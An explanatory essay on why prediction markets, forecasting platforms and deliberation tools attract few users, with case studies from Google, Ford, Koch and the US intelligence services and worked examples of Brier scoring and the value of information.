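# Why tools for better collective reasoning often fail to find users

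## What these tools do and who has to use them

Collective reasoning tools combine many people's information or arguments to help a group form better beliefs or make better decisions. People have been building such tools for decades, including prediction markets, forecasting platforms, argument maps, fact-checks and deliberation software. Many worked as intended but attracted few users, or attracted users who wanted something else from them.

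A clear example is the prediction market that the US intelligence agencies ran on their classified network from 2010 to 2020, where staff could bet points on world events. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 of the agencies' written reports with the market's probabilities for the same events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416. Yet almost no report cited the market. One of the 25 national security professionals interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever did.

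### Five kinds of tool

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at $0.60, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60%. Someone who believes the chance is 75% expects to make 15 cents on each contract bought at that price, and their buying pushes the price up. Trading thus combines many people's knowledge into one number. Prediction markets work badly when liquidity is low, meaning even small trades move the price a lot.

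Forecasting platforms mostly use prediction polls instead of trading. In these polls, people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. On Metaculus, anyone can sign up and enter a probability, and the site publishes a time-weighted combination of all the entries, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The choice of algorithm matters a good deal. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to markets or polls on 261 events, and the market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. But according to Samotin and colleagues, a government-funded forecasting competition produced poll forecasts more accurate than the intelligence market's, and the winning team's algorithm gave extra weight to people with strong records.

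Markets and polls both need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes or no. Stastny and Lehner give a made-up example that resembles real ones. A report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" in the coming year. To put this to a market, someone has to turn it into a question such as whether two named groups will clash before 1 January 2014, where a clash means at least 100 deaths within one week and at least 10 on each side. This question has a checkable answer, but it is much narrower than the worry that prompted it.

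An argument map is a diagram or outline that shows claims as separate items and marks which ones support or oppose others. For example, the top claim might be "The city should close this street to cars". The objection that shops would lose customers would appear below it, and a survey of shoppers that provides evidence against the objection would appear below that. A newcomer can see which points are still unanswered without reading a long comment thread in order.

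Fact-checks are published verdicts on specific public claims, with supporting evidence. A newsroom fact-check fits the definition of a collective reasoning tool only loosely, since a few journalists do the work for a large public. Community Notes fits it better, since volunteers on the social network X write and rate the short corrections. It selects notes by bridging, which means ranking content by agreement among people who usually disagree rather than by total votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) finds a version of the same idea in Polis, the best-known deliberation software.

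Deliberation software lets a large group find where its members agree and disagree without everyone meeting in one room. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains Polis, one such tool, with the toy question of whether cats or dogs make the better pet. Participants see one short statement at a time ("Dogs are more loyal", "Cats require less care") and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can submit a new one for others to vote on. The software then sorts participants into two to five groups by their voting patterns and shows which statements divide the groups and which ones they agree on.

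### How to score a forecast

Markets and forecasting platforms have an advantage over the other three kinds of tool because anyone can eventually check their forecasts against what happened.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because one event that fails to happen after a 70% forecast proves very little. The intelligence market was rather poorly calibrated. Stastny and Lehner found 15 questions on which it gave a probability between 60% and 80%, and only 4 of those events happened. For the reports, 8 of the 24 events in the same range happened. Both overestimated how often events would happen, though the market was better calibrated across the whole range of probabilities.

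The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to one event and 30% to another, and suppose that only the first happens:

- First event: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Second event: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

If only the second event had happened, the two squared gaps would have been 0.64 and 0.49, for a score of 0.565. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. The same two forecasts can therefore score far better or far worse than that, depending on which event happened, so it takes many questions to separate skill from luck.

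The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. A little algebra shows why this one qualifies. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score on that event is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

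The last term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so expects a score of 0.16. If they round up to 100% for effect, they expect 0.20.

Published scores use two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles the result and makes 2 the worst possible score. The forecasting firm Hypermind still reports scores this way. On that scale, the forecaster above would get 0.13 for the same performance.

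Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. Brier works through ten days of rain forecasts, with rain on three of the days. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts in the example scored better, at about 0.095, because they were high on most of the wet days and low on most of the dry ones.

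*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) reports a Brier score of 0.188 for the intelligence market and 0.252 for the intelligence reports. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, Stastny and Lehner had asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probability each report implied. Before reading the reports, the analysts had recorded their own forecasts, which scored 0.194, about as well as the market. Mandel suspects that the analysts' own opinions influenced their estimates of what the reports meant. In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answer that this influence was small, and that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understood them. The exchange leaves it uncertain how accurate the reports were, but it gives no reason to think the market was less accurate, so inaccuracy is not a promising explanation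 for why so few analysts cited the market.

The forecasts that score best may not be the ones that help people most. Brier began his 1950 paper with this complaint, which meteorologists had been making for decades.

### Four roles

Saying that a tool "has no users" is ambiguous, because a collective reasoning tool needs people in four roles: contributors enter judgments, readers look at the output, decision-makers could act on it, and payers fund the tool. One person can fill several roles, as when a trader also follows the prices, but often the people in different roles don't know one another.

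| Tool | Contributor | Reader | Decision-maker | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Traders | Anyone who follows the price | A manager or official with a choice that depends on the event | A sponsor, or the traders through fees |
| Forecasting platform | Volunteer or paid forecasters | Visitors to the site, clients | The same | Grant-makers, clients |
| Argument map | People who enter claims and objections | People trying to follow the dispute | The group that has to settle it | A school, a firm or a grant-maker |
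| Fact-check | Journalists or volunteer note-writers | The public | Voters, editors, people about to share the claim | Donors, publishers, online platforms |
| Deliberation software | Participants who vote on statements | Participants and the organiser | The public body or group that asked | Usually the organiser or a grant-maker |

The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin described the danger of this arrangement early, in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), a paper on software for groups ("CSCW" stands for computer-supported cooperative work). His first example was automatic meeting scheduling. A manager names the people who should attend, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a free hour. The manager benefits, but the subordinates have to keep calendars they would not otherwise keep, so most of them don't bother. The program then finds every hour free and books one when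 many of them are busy. Grudin thought email avoided this problem because senders and receivers share the work and the benefit about equally.

Grudin also argued that companies kept paying for such software because the managers who approved it could easily picture the benefit to people like themselves but overlooked the extra work it would mean for everybody else. People can make the same mistake with collective reasoning tools, which involve more roles to misjudge.

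Any of the four can be missing. Companies often lack contributors. According to *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, most firms that run such a system struggle to keep people taking part. A firm with 100,000 employees can still run one because it needs only the hundred or so who enjoy forecasting, but a firm of 200 probably can't. Readers are missing when a careful fact-check reaches only people who never believed the claim, or when nobody opens an argument map except its author.

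Some 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the intelligence market, but it lacked people who would use them. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market at first, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency decided that running a finished system was not its job, and in 2020 the funding ran out as well. Other forecasting work has had generous funding but influenced few decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* says that donors in the effective altruism movement have given nearly $100 million to forecasting, and argues that it has brought no tangible gains.

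A missing decision-maker is the easiest gap to overlook, because a tool can attract many contributors without one. People who trade in prediction markets for fun or profit don't need anybody to act on the price. Server logs make the gap harder to notice because they mostly record contributors. Gelauff gathered 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes in total, but the votes can't show whether the organisers did anything differently afterwards.

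The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of it, so information that would not change the decision has no value. If a manager will cancel a project only when the chance of missing the deadline exceeds 90%, a forecast that moves from 40% to 60% is worth nothing to that manager, however well calibrated it is. In a 2021 report on prediction markets for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland treat whether a market changes decisions as the central test. If it changes none, they write, its impact will normally be negligible no matter how accurate it is.

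### Candidate explanations

It is much easier to establish that these tools go unused than to establish why. Yagudin and colleagues were far surer that prediction markets fail to gain adoption than they were of any particular reason for it. Grudin had expected as much for group software in general, where success or failure depends on training, office politics and management support all at once. Eight explanations come up again and again, and several can be true of the same tool:

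- The information changes no decision.
- It costs more to produce than it is worth.
- It threatens someone's position. Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) calls forecasting tournaments "threatening to elites".
- People prefer confirmation to accuracy.
- The format is laborious, for those who write in it or those who read it.
- Too few other people are there to make joining worthwhile.
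- Nobody pays, even though many might benefit.
- The law forbids it.

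## Prediction markets inside companies

Employees often know that a project is in trouble before senior managers do, and many keep quiet because delivering bad news is risky. A prediction market gives them a way to act on what they know without confronting anyone. At Siemens, for example, an internal market predicted that the firm would miss a software deadline that its planning tools indicated it could meet. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by Yagudin and colleagues, describes this case and lists more than 25 large organisations that have tried such markets, including Boeing, Intel, Microsoft and General Electric. Most used them only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales better than the company's own process did, but it seems to have ended along with the firm's collaboration with outside academics.

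### Google's two markets

In 2005, a group of Google employees built a prediction market called Prophit during work time the company let them spend on their own projects. One of them, Bo Cowgill, later became an economist and studied the market's records with Eric Zitzewitz of Dartmouth College. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) explain in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that most of the serious questions were about whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. A question about the number of Gmail users had five ranges as possible answers. The product manager chose the ranges to be equally likely, so a price well above 20 cents on the dollar meant that traders disagreed with the manager.

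Google employees traded in a play currency called Goobles (The Dartmouth, 2008). At the end of each quarter, Google converted everyone's balance into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. It used a raffle because giving the prize to the richest trader would have encouraged people to bet on long shots. With a raffle, doubling your balance only doubled your number of tickets.

Participation in Google's internal market was good. Google reported more than a thousand traders and 146 events in an early announcement, quoted in IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*. By September 2007, the market had attracted 1,465 traders, who had made about 70,000 trades on 270 questions. A third of the questions were on "fun" topics, which the organisers included to draw people to the other questions.

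Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page, and on at least one occasion they seem to have changed what executives did. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it was looking for, and made the hire that quarter. Anyone who had bet against the hire lost, even if the bet was reasonable when they made it. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *The death and life of prediction markets at Google* argued that informed traders would learn to avoid questions where managers could read the price and react.

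Many of the questions executives cared about most were off limits. Prophit covered just over 60% of Google's quarterly goals. Google left out some of the others because they would have exposed confidential information to too many employees, and it also excluded the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that if a market showed the probability of a secret acquisition, everyone who saw the price would become an insider under securities law.

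Prophit wound down after its founders left and nobody else knew what to do with it. Google's own history dates it from 2005 to 2007, while an AI-generated abstract of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) says it ended in 2011. The later date may be closer, since The Dartmouth still described the market in the present tense in January 2008. The abstract also says that American gambling law stopped a plan to open Prophit to the public.

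Dan Schwarz, the engineer who wrote that essay, started Google's second market, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning unusually hard. It attracted far more people than the first. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees. Users could click once to say that the probability should be higher or lower, or could enter a range and a confidence level, which the software turned into offers to buy and sell. Traders with good records could place larger bets, which moved the price more. Anyone could propose a question, and a team of moderators rewrote questions whose outcomes would have been hard to judge. Traders again used play money, though some won prizes such as iPads.

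Schwarz and Taylor call the market "fairly accurate", based on a chart of its first 200 probability questions. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the chart was less impressive, and a real-money market would have corrected some of the errors. The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2021 saw no sign that executives paid the market much attention. Its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office.

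Schwarz later concluded that he had been asking the wrong questions. One Gleangen question was whether Google would put language models into Gmail by spring 2023, but executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would put them into Outlook. Questions about competitors also avoid most of the office politics, because a pessimistic forecast doesn't embarrass colleagues. By August 2024 the team was still trying to make Gleangen useful to senior management, and in Asterisk (2026) Schwarz describes it as Google's current market. It has lasted at least as long as Prophit's data series and had many more contributors, but there is still little public evidence that it has changed a major decision.

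### Accuracy at Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared Prophit with markets at Ford and at Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. The three firms set up their markets quite differently.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
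| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun topics | Weekly sales, new car features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes a quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower (sales only) | 8% to 9% lower |

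At Google, a trade needed another employee on the other side. Ford and Koch bought software from Inkling Markets. Its automated market maker always offers to trade and raises its price when people buy. This solves low liquidity, but the organiser has to choose a sensible starting price. Otherwise the first person to log in makes an easy profit, and the rankings reflect speed more than knowledge.

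The comparison with experts is strongest at Ford, which employed professional forecasters because it needed sales estimates to plan purchasing and production. But the sample covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a gap of that size could have arisen by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.104). The results at Google and Koch are statistically firmer, but the markets there were compared with weaker forecasts. The "expert forecast" was usually inferred from the ranges someone chose when setting up the question, and that person may not have tried very hard. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also had ties to Google. Cowgill helped create its market and later received financial support and data from the company, and Zitzewitz had been a visiting scientist there. Still, the markets had lower error than the expert forecasts in every comparison.

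The main flaw of these markets was optimism. At Google, contracts on the outcome the company wanted were overpriced by roughly 10 cents on the dollar, and by about 24 cents when the question was whether a project would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress managers and perhaps because they believed in it. Mood also seems to have played a part. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose, and that newly hired employees tended to bet optimistically.

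The optimism bias in Google's markets had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied. Experienced traders bet against it and made money, while traders who did badly tended to stop trading. Koch's markets showed almost no bias from the start, possibly because they covered events that Koch's staff could not influence. If markets improve with practice, a firm that runs only a short trial will mostly see the forecasts its market makes when it is least accurate.

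Ford's least accurate market was on whether proposed features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group. Traders gave middling prices to features with mixed support among employees, and focus groups apparently never liked those features enough. Yet Ford said in a 2011 press release that it had dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier because of the trading. Since the market was too optimistic, a low price was probably a stronger warning than it looked. The forecasts didn't have to be well calibrated to be useful, because Ford had a specific decision to make with them.

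### What a forecast is worth to a firm

Suppose a company may launch a product late. A contingency plan costs $100,000 and saves $400,000 if the launch is late, but nothing otherwise. If the probability of lateness is p, buying the plan has an expected gain of

$400,000 × p − $100,000,

which is positive whenever p is above 25%. Managers think the chance is 30%, so they buy the plan, for an expected gain of $20,000. (Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so 30% is not an unusual figure.)

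Now suppose the company can first consult a market that will move the estimate to either 10% or 50%, with equal chance:

- At 50%, the company buys the plan and expects to gain $100,000.
- At 10%, buying would lose $60,000 on average, so the company doesn't buy and gains nothing.

The average of the two is $50,000, compared with $20,000 without the market, so the market is worth $30,000. All of that value comes from the times the company avoids buying a plan it probably won't need.

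If the market can only move the estimate to 26% or 34%, the company buys the plan either way, so the market is worth nothing. The expected gains of $4,000 and $36,000 average $20,000, which is what the company expected without the market. Moving the estimate to 24% or 36% would be worth $2,000, because the company wouldn't buy the plan at 24%. Perfect foresight would be worth only $70,000. The company would buy the plan 30% of the time and gain $300,000 each time, for an average of $90,000, compared with $20,000 without the market.

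An optimistic market can do harm. If traders put the chance of lateness at 10% when it is really 34%, the company would skip a plan with an expected gain of $36,000. That error is about as large as the average bias in Google's questions about finishing on time.

These sums look small next to the cost of running a market. Michael Story worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting research project, and now works with a group of forecasters called the Swift Centre. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he puts the cost at six figures or more, including software, prizes, someone to keep people interested, and many hours of writing questions. At $100,000, a firm would need four decisions like the one above to break even.

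Employees' time may cost more than everything else. Yagudin and colleagues imagine 20 people, each earning $50 to $500 an hour and spending one to four hours on a question, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000. The top of that range exceeds the $30,000 that the market was worth. For Google's first market, they guess a total wage cost of $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. If $1.5 million is right and covers the period that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, Google needed about 50 decisions worth $30,000 each to recover it. Only about 125 of the 270 questions concerned Google's own products, projects and decisions, so roughly two in five of those 125 would have had to be worth that much. The true cost was lower if the traders would otherwise have wasted the time, and a single forecast about a very large project could have paid for the system.

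The alternatives have also improved. Yagudin and colleagues note that prediction markets beat the sales and scheduling methods of twenty years ago, but that companies can now buy specialised software for both jobs. For questions that need no inside knowledge, they suggest using outside forecasting services. In 2021 they put the price of a tournament or a large set of questions on Metaculus at $1,000 to $5,000. They advised Upstart against an internal market, except perhaps for limited uses. They had an interest in recommending outside services, because their own forecasting group, Samotsvety, was one of those they listed.

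This calculation leaves out some benefits. The manager who started Koch's market wanted colleagues to think in probabilities and face up to their mistakes, and believed that this helped the rest of the team's work, which would make the market partly a form of training. Story agrees that forecasting tournaments are good at identifying skilled forecasters, though a firm could learn who they are by running one for a few months and then stopping.

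### Office politics or the wrong questions

When the study of Google, Ford and Koch drew attention in 2015, the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, pointed out that the companies had discontinued theirs (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). Two people with long experience of forecasting in organisations disagree about why companies keep dropping these markets.

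Adam Siegel founded Inkling Markets in 2006 and a second forecasting company, Cultivate Labs, in 2014. He says the two have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. By his account, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior people ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was poor. In his experience, managers welcome forecasts that support what they already want to do but ignore those that would force them to admit a mistake or give up some control, even on practical matters such as a budget overrun or a late launch. He thinks ignoring forecasts often causes low participation too, since employees have little reason to forecast if nobody uses the answers.

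Story accepts that politics matters but thinks forecasters blame it too readily. He was responding to interviews with intelligence officials that emphasised bureaucracy and a lack of interest in probabilities. Leaders who are keen on prediction markets often approach him, and he nearly always advises them against setting one up. His main reason is that traders want a fair game with clear rules, which pushes organisers towards questions such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date. But the leader wanted to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. A market also covers only the questions someone has thought to ask, so it is unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody has noticed.

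Both men have a commercial interest in their explanations. Siegel blames his customers rather than his product. His clients didn't cite inaccuracy, but this is weaker evidence for his account than it seems, because many of them may never have checked. Story's account favours the Swift Centre, which offers written briefings from skilled forecasters as an alternative to internal markets. But Siegel has moved in a similar direction, in effect conceding much of Story's argument. He now says that a bare probability on a narrow question doesn't persuade senior leaders, and his team puts forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few plausible futures.

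The published record has some evidence for each of them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Managers are unlikely to close a market whose questions don't matter to them, so these cases favour Siegel. But the firms are anonymous, and managers may have had other motives, such as keeping a problem they already knew about from the whole staff or avoiding the creation of inside information. Koch also fits Siegel's view of participation. At Koch, 57 of the 58 people invited took part and made an average of 220 trades each, with no prize money, compared with averages of 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. But Koch had hand-picked its traders, so this doesn't prove that management's interest made the difference.

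Gleangen is better evidence for at least a version of Story's argument. It had enough contributors, with more than 10,000 people taking part, but executives would have preferred different questions. The questions they wanted were just as precise as the ones they got, so the problem was more the choice of subject than the need for strict resolution criteria. Ford's experience with the vacuum cleaner suggests that even a narrow question can affect a decision when the organiser chooses it with that decision in mind.

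A better test would be to ask managers, before trading opens, which decision a forecast could change and at what probability. If most can't name one, Story is right that the questions are the problem. If they name a threshold but do nothing when the price crosses it, Siegel's explanation looks better, especially if they act on welcome forecasts and ignore unwelcome ones. Measuring the effect on results would be much harder. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals got a market and compare their outcomes with the rest, but they calculated that with so few goals they could detect only an implausibly large effect. A convincing study would probably have to pool records from many firms, and a vendor with 150 past clients is one of the few organisations that could supply them.

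## Crowd forecasting in the American and British intelligence services

The American government's most notorious attempt at a prediction market ended before anyone had made a trade. Yet intelligence services seem to have more reason than most companies to use crowd forecasts. They employ thousands of people to judge what will happen abroad, and a wrong judgment can do far more harm than a late product launch.

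### The Policy Analysis Market

In late July 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced an online market where people could bet on political events in the Middle East. Politicians and newspaper columnists objected to the government taking bets on terrorist attacks and the fate of foreign leaders. DARPA cancelled the project the day after announcing it, and John Poindexter, the retired admiral in charge, later resigned.

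*DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney 2004) describes the agency's plan for a market covering eight countries, with contracts on their economic health, civil stability and military activity, and later contracts on particular events such as American recognition of Palestine. Trading would have opened on 1 October 2003 to 1,000 people, with a target of at least 10,000 by January. No bet could exceed $100. The government would always have offered to trade, and it expected to lose money on average to better-informed traders, in effect paying them for their information.

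Traders could also bet on combinations of events. An example on the project's website paired the survival of the Iraqi regime through a month of war with the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy. The prices were only illustrative:

| | Monarchy falls | Monarchy survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi regime survives the month | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Iraqi regime does not survive | $0.05 | $0.45 | $0.50 |
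| Total | $0.35 | $0.65 | $1.00 |

Dividing $0.30 by $0.50 gives a 60% chance that the monarchy falls if the Iraqi regime survives. The same calculation for the second row gives 10%. An official who saw only the overall figure of 35% would miss how much Jordan's stability depended on a quick war, and knowing that might have changed a plan.

The most alarming charge, that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks, was weak because bets of $100 would have earned them very little and they could already speculate in oil or airline shares. According to Looney, DARPA had not listed assassinations among its likely contracts either. But its own example involved the fall of a friendly king, so the critics had some basis for finding the market unpleasant. Looney mainly doubted the market's usefulness. He expected it to do well on broad subjects such as Saudi economic growth and badly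 on imminent attacks, which security officials most wanted to foresee.

Nobody found out whether he was right. Political revulsion was enough to end the project. Expense doesn't explain the cancellation, since the launch would have cost perhaps less than $1 million, and there was no record of bad forecasts. Looney suggested that the government could still run a version for its own analysts on a secure network, and a few years later the intelligence agencies built something close to that.

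### Ten years on a classified network

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010. Its founders were IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and an office under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them. Only people with top-secret clearance could trade, and they bet points rather than money, which might have created conflicts of interest. Without cash or outside speculators, the market avoided most of what had caused offence in 2003, so revulsion is a poor explanation for why so few reports cited it.

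A shortage of contributors is a poor explanation too. The 4,300 people who took part averaged about 44 forecasts each, roughly the same as Google's traders, though several hundred regulars probably accounted for most of the activity. One official told Samotin and colleagues that many analysts joined because they found it interesting and enjoyable. Another, who never used the forecasts in his own work as an analyst, had assumed the traders were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

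Neither IARPA nor the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took permanent ownership of the market. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, describe this as a common problem in government research. Researchers stop paying for a system before its intended users think it is ready, and the system is abandoned. They add that some earlier forecasting programmes had no particular user in mind, and that a better probability estimate is harder to show off than a stealth aircraft.

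This explains the market's closure in 2020 better than its limited use in the ten years before. Any analyst with access could have cited the market while it was running, but by one estimate only one or two finished reports a year did.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also funded a forecasting competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Teams of researchers recruited members of the public, asked them for probabilities of world events and competed to combine the answers most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to avoid common biases and to start from base rates, or how often similar events happen. Putting forecasters in teams also improved their forecasts. The project called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters and gave their answers extra weight.

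Ciocca and colleagues say the project beat the classified market by 25% to 30%. That figure deserves some caution, because it first became public through a leak to a newspaper columnist and much of the data behind it is classified. Even so, people using public information seem to have done at least as well as people with access to secrets, which makes the agencies' response more surprising. The agencies circulated the project's training course among analysts, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the project's forecasts in a finished report.

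The training may have spread because the organisation had to change so little to adopt it. Analysts could take the course and go on writing reports in the usual way. But an analyst who cited the forecasts would have had to tell a senior reader that a crowd of volunteers disagreed with the agency's specialist.

### How good the evidence of accuracy was

An analyst who wanted to justify citing the classified market could have pointed to Stastny and Lehner's comparison of its forecasts with intelligence reports, once it appeared in 2018. The reports set a demanding standard because they were widely respected assessments that several agencies had agreed on. They were published between October 2012 and May 2014. Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from them, of which 71 had precise resolution criteria and 28 kept the reports' looser wording. Five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities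 they implied, with between one and four of them answering each question.

More recent news can explain at most part of the market's lead over the reports. Traders did have the advantage of seeing news that arrived after a report came out, and the delay between publication and trading ranged from 13 to 237 days. But the market's lead was no larger on the questions with the longest delays. When the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, the reports' average error fell only from 0.416 to 0.394, still well above the market's.

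The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. Their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. Official standards issued in 2015 tie verbal phrases to numerical ranges, but the ranges are wide. "Likely", for example, covers 55% to 80%.

This vagueness also makes the reports hard to score, which is the basis of Mandel's objection. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the probabilities readers inferred from the reports and their own earlier estimates. The reports also scored as more accurate when the reader was a better forecaster. Their average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 across the five readers, so measured accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

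Mandel also pointed out that traders choose which questions to answer and when, while report writers are usually assigned a topic and a deadline. So even if the market outperformed the reports, combining many opinions might not be the reason. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts using conventional methods, with some analysts answering in words and others in numbers. Such a trial would also have avoided the argument over how much the readers' own opinions had mattered.

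A sceptical official could therefore reasonably have doubted the size of the market's advantage. The market was also less well calibrated than Canadian intelligence analysts had been in earlier research, although Stastny and Lehner thought the questions in their study were unusually hard.

One of their less noticed results may better explain why officials kept reading the reports. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's forecast after reading it. One reader began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and then dropped to 25%. In 32 of these cases, the new estimate was closer to what happened. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reports' account of causes, which a market price doesn't provide, could help a reader even when the forecast was misleading.

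### What 25 officials said

Samotin and colleagues interviewed their 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The group included regional analysts, military planners and ambassadors, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers had drawn five possible explanations from earlier work on technology adoption, risk communication and bureaucratic politics. They sorted the officials' answers by explanation, counting an answer under each one it seemed related to. On average, an interviewee's answers fitted 1.8 of the five explanations.

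| Explanation | Interviewees | Share | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by citing crowd forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | 56% | Decision-makers can't act on a numerical probability |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 | 48% | Analysts and officials don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try new tools |
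| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% | People distrust a method they can't follow |

The published percentages combine two different complaints under the heading of bureaucratic politics. Some officials thought crowd forecasting threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and created a record of who had been wrong. Others said that analysts had specific tasks to finish and nobody was assigned to introduce new methods. Clear responsibility and a budget might solve the second problem, but they would do little to reassure a manager who fears having their accuracy scored publicly.

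The comments on lack of interest are closer to Michael Story's view that forecasters ask the wrong questions. One official said that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This holds only when the probability at which an official would act lies outside that range. Another official thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". But Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which fine differences in probability affected national security professionals' decisions.

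Most officials who complained about lack of interest thought one senior person, preferably with control over money, could fix it by asking for the forecasts. If a few appeared in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, analysts elsewhere would have a reason to use them. For this reason, Samotin and colleagues regard lack of interest among policymakers as the most basic barrier. Their argument is plausible, but the interview counts don't establish it, because 15, 14 and 12 people out of 25 are too close to rank the barriers. A powerful sponsor could also get the forecasts cited often without improving any decisions.

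Requiring citations would be more direct. Sixty percent of the interviewees supported making analysts mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Some of the others predicted that analysts would comply only as a formality.

Ciocca and colleagues appear to draw on the same interviews, since some of the quotations match almost word for word. They report that most officials preferred percentages to phrases such as "likely", and that officials also wanted to know who had made a forecast and why. So a general dislike of numbers probably doesn't explain the lack of interest in the market's probabilities. Officials may have wanted numbers that bore on their decisions, with reasons attached, in the reports they already read.

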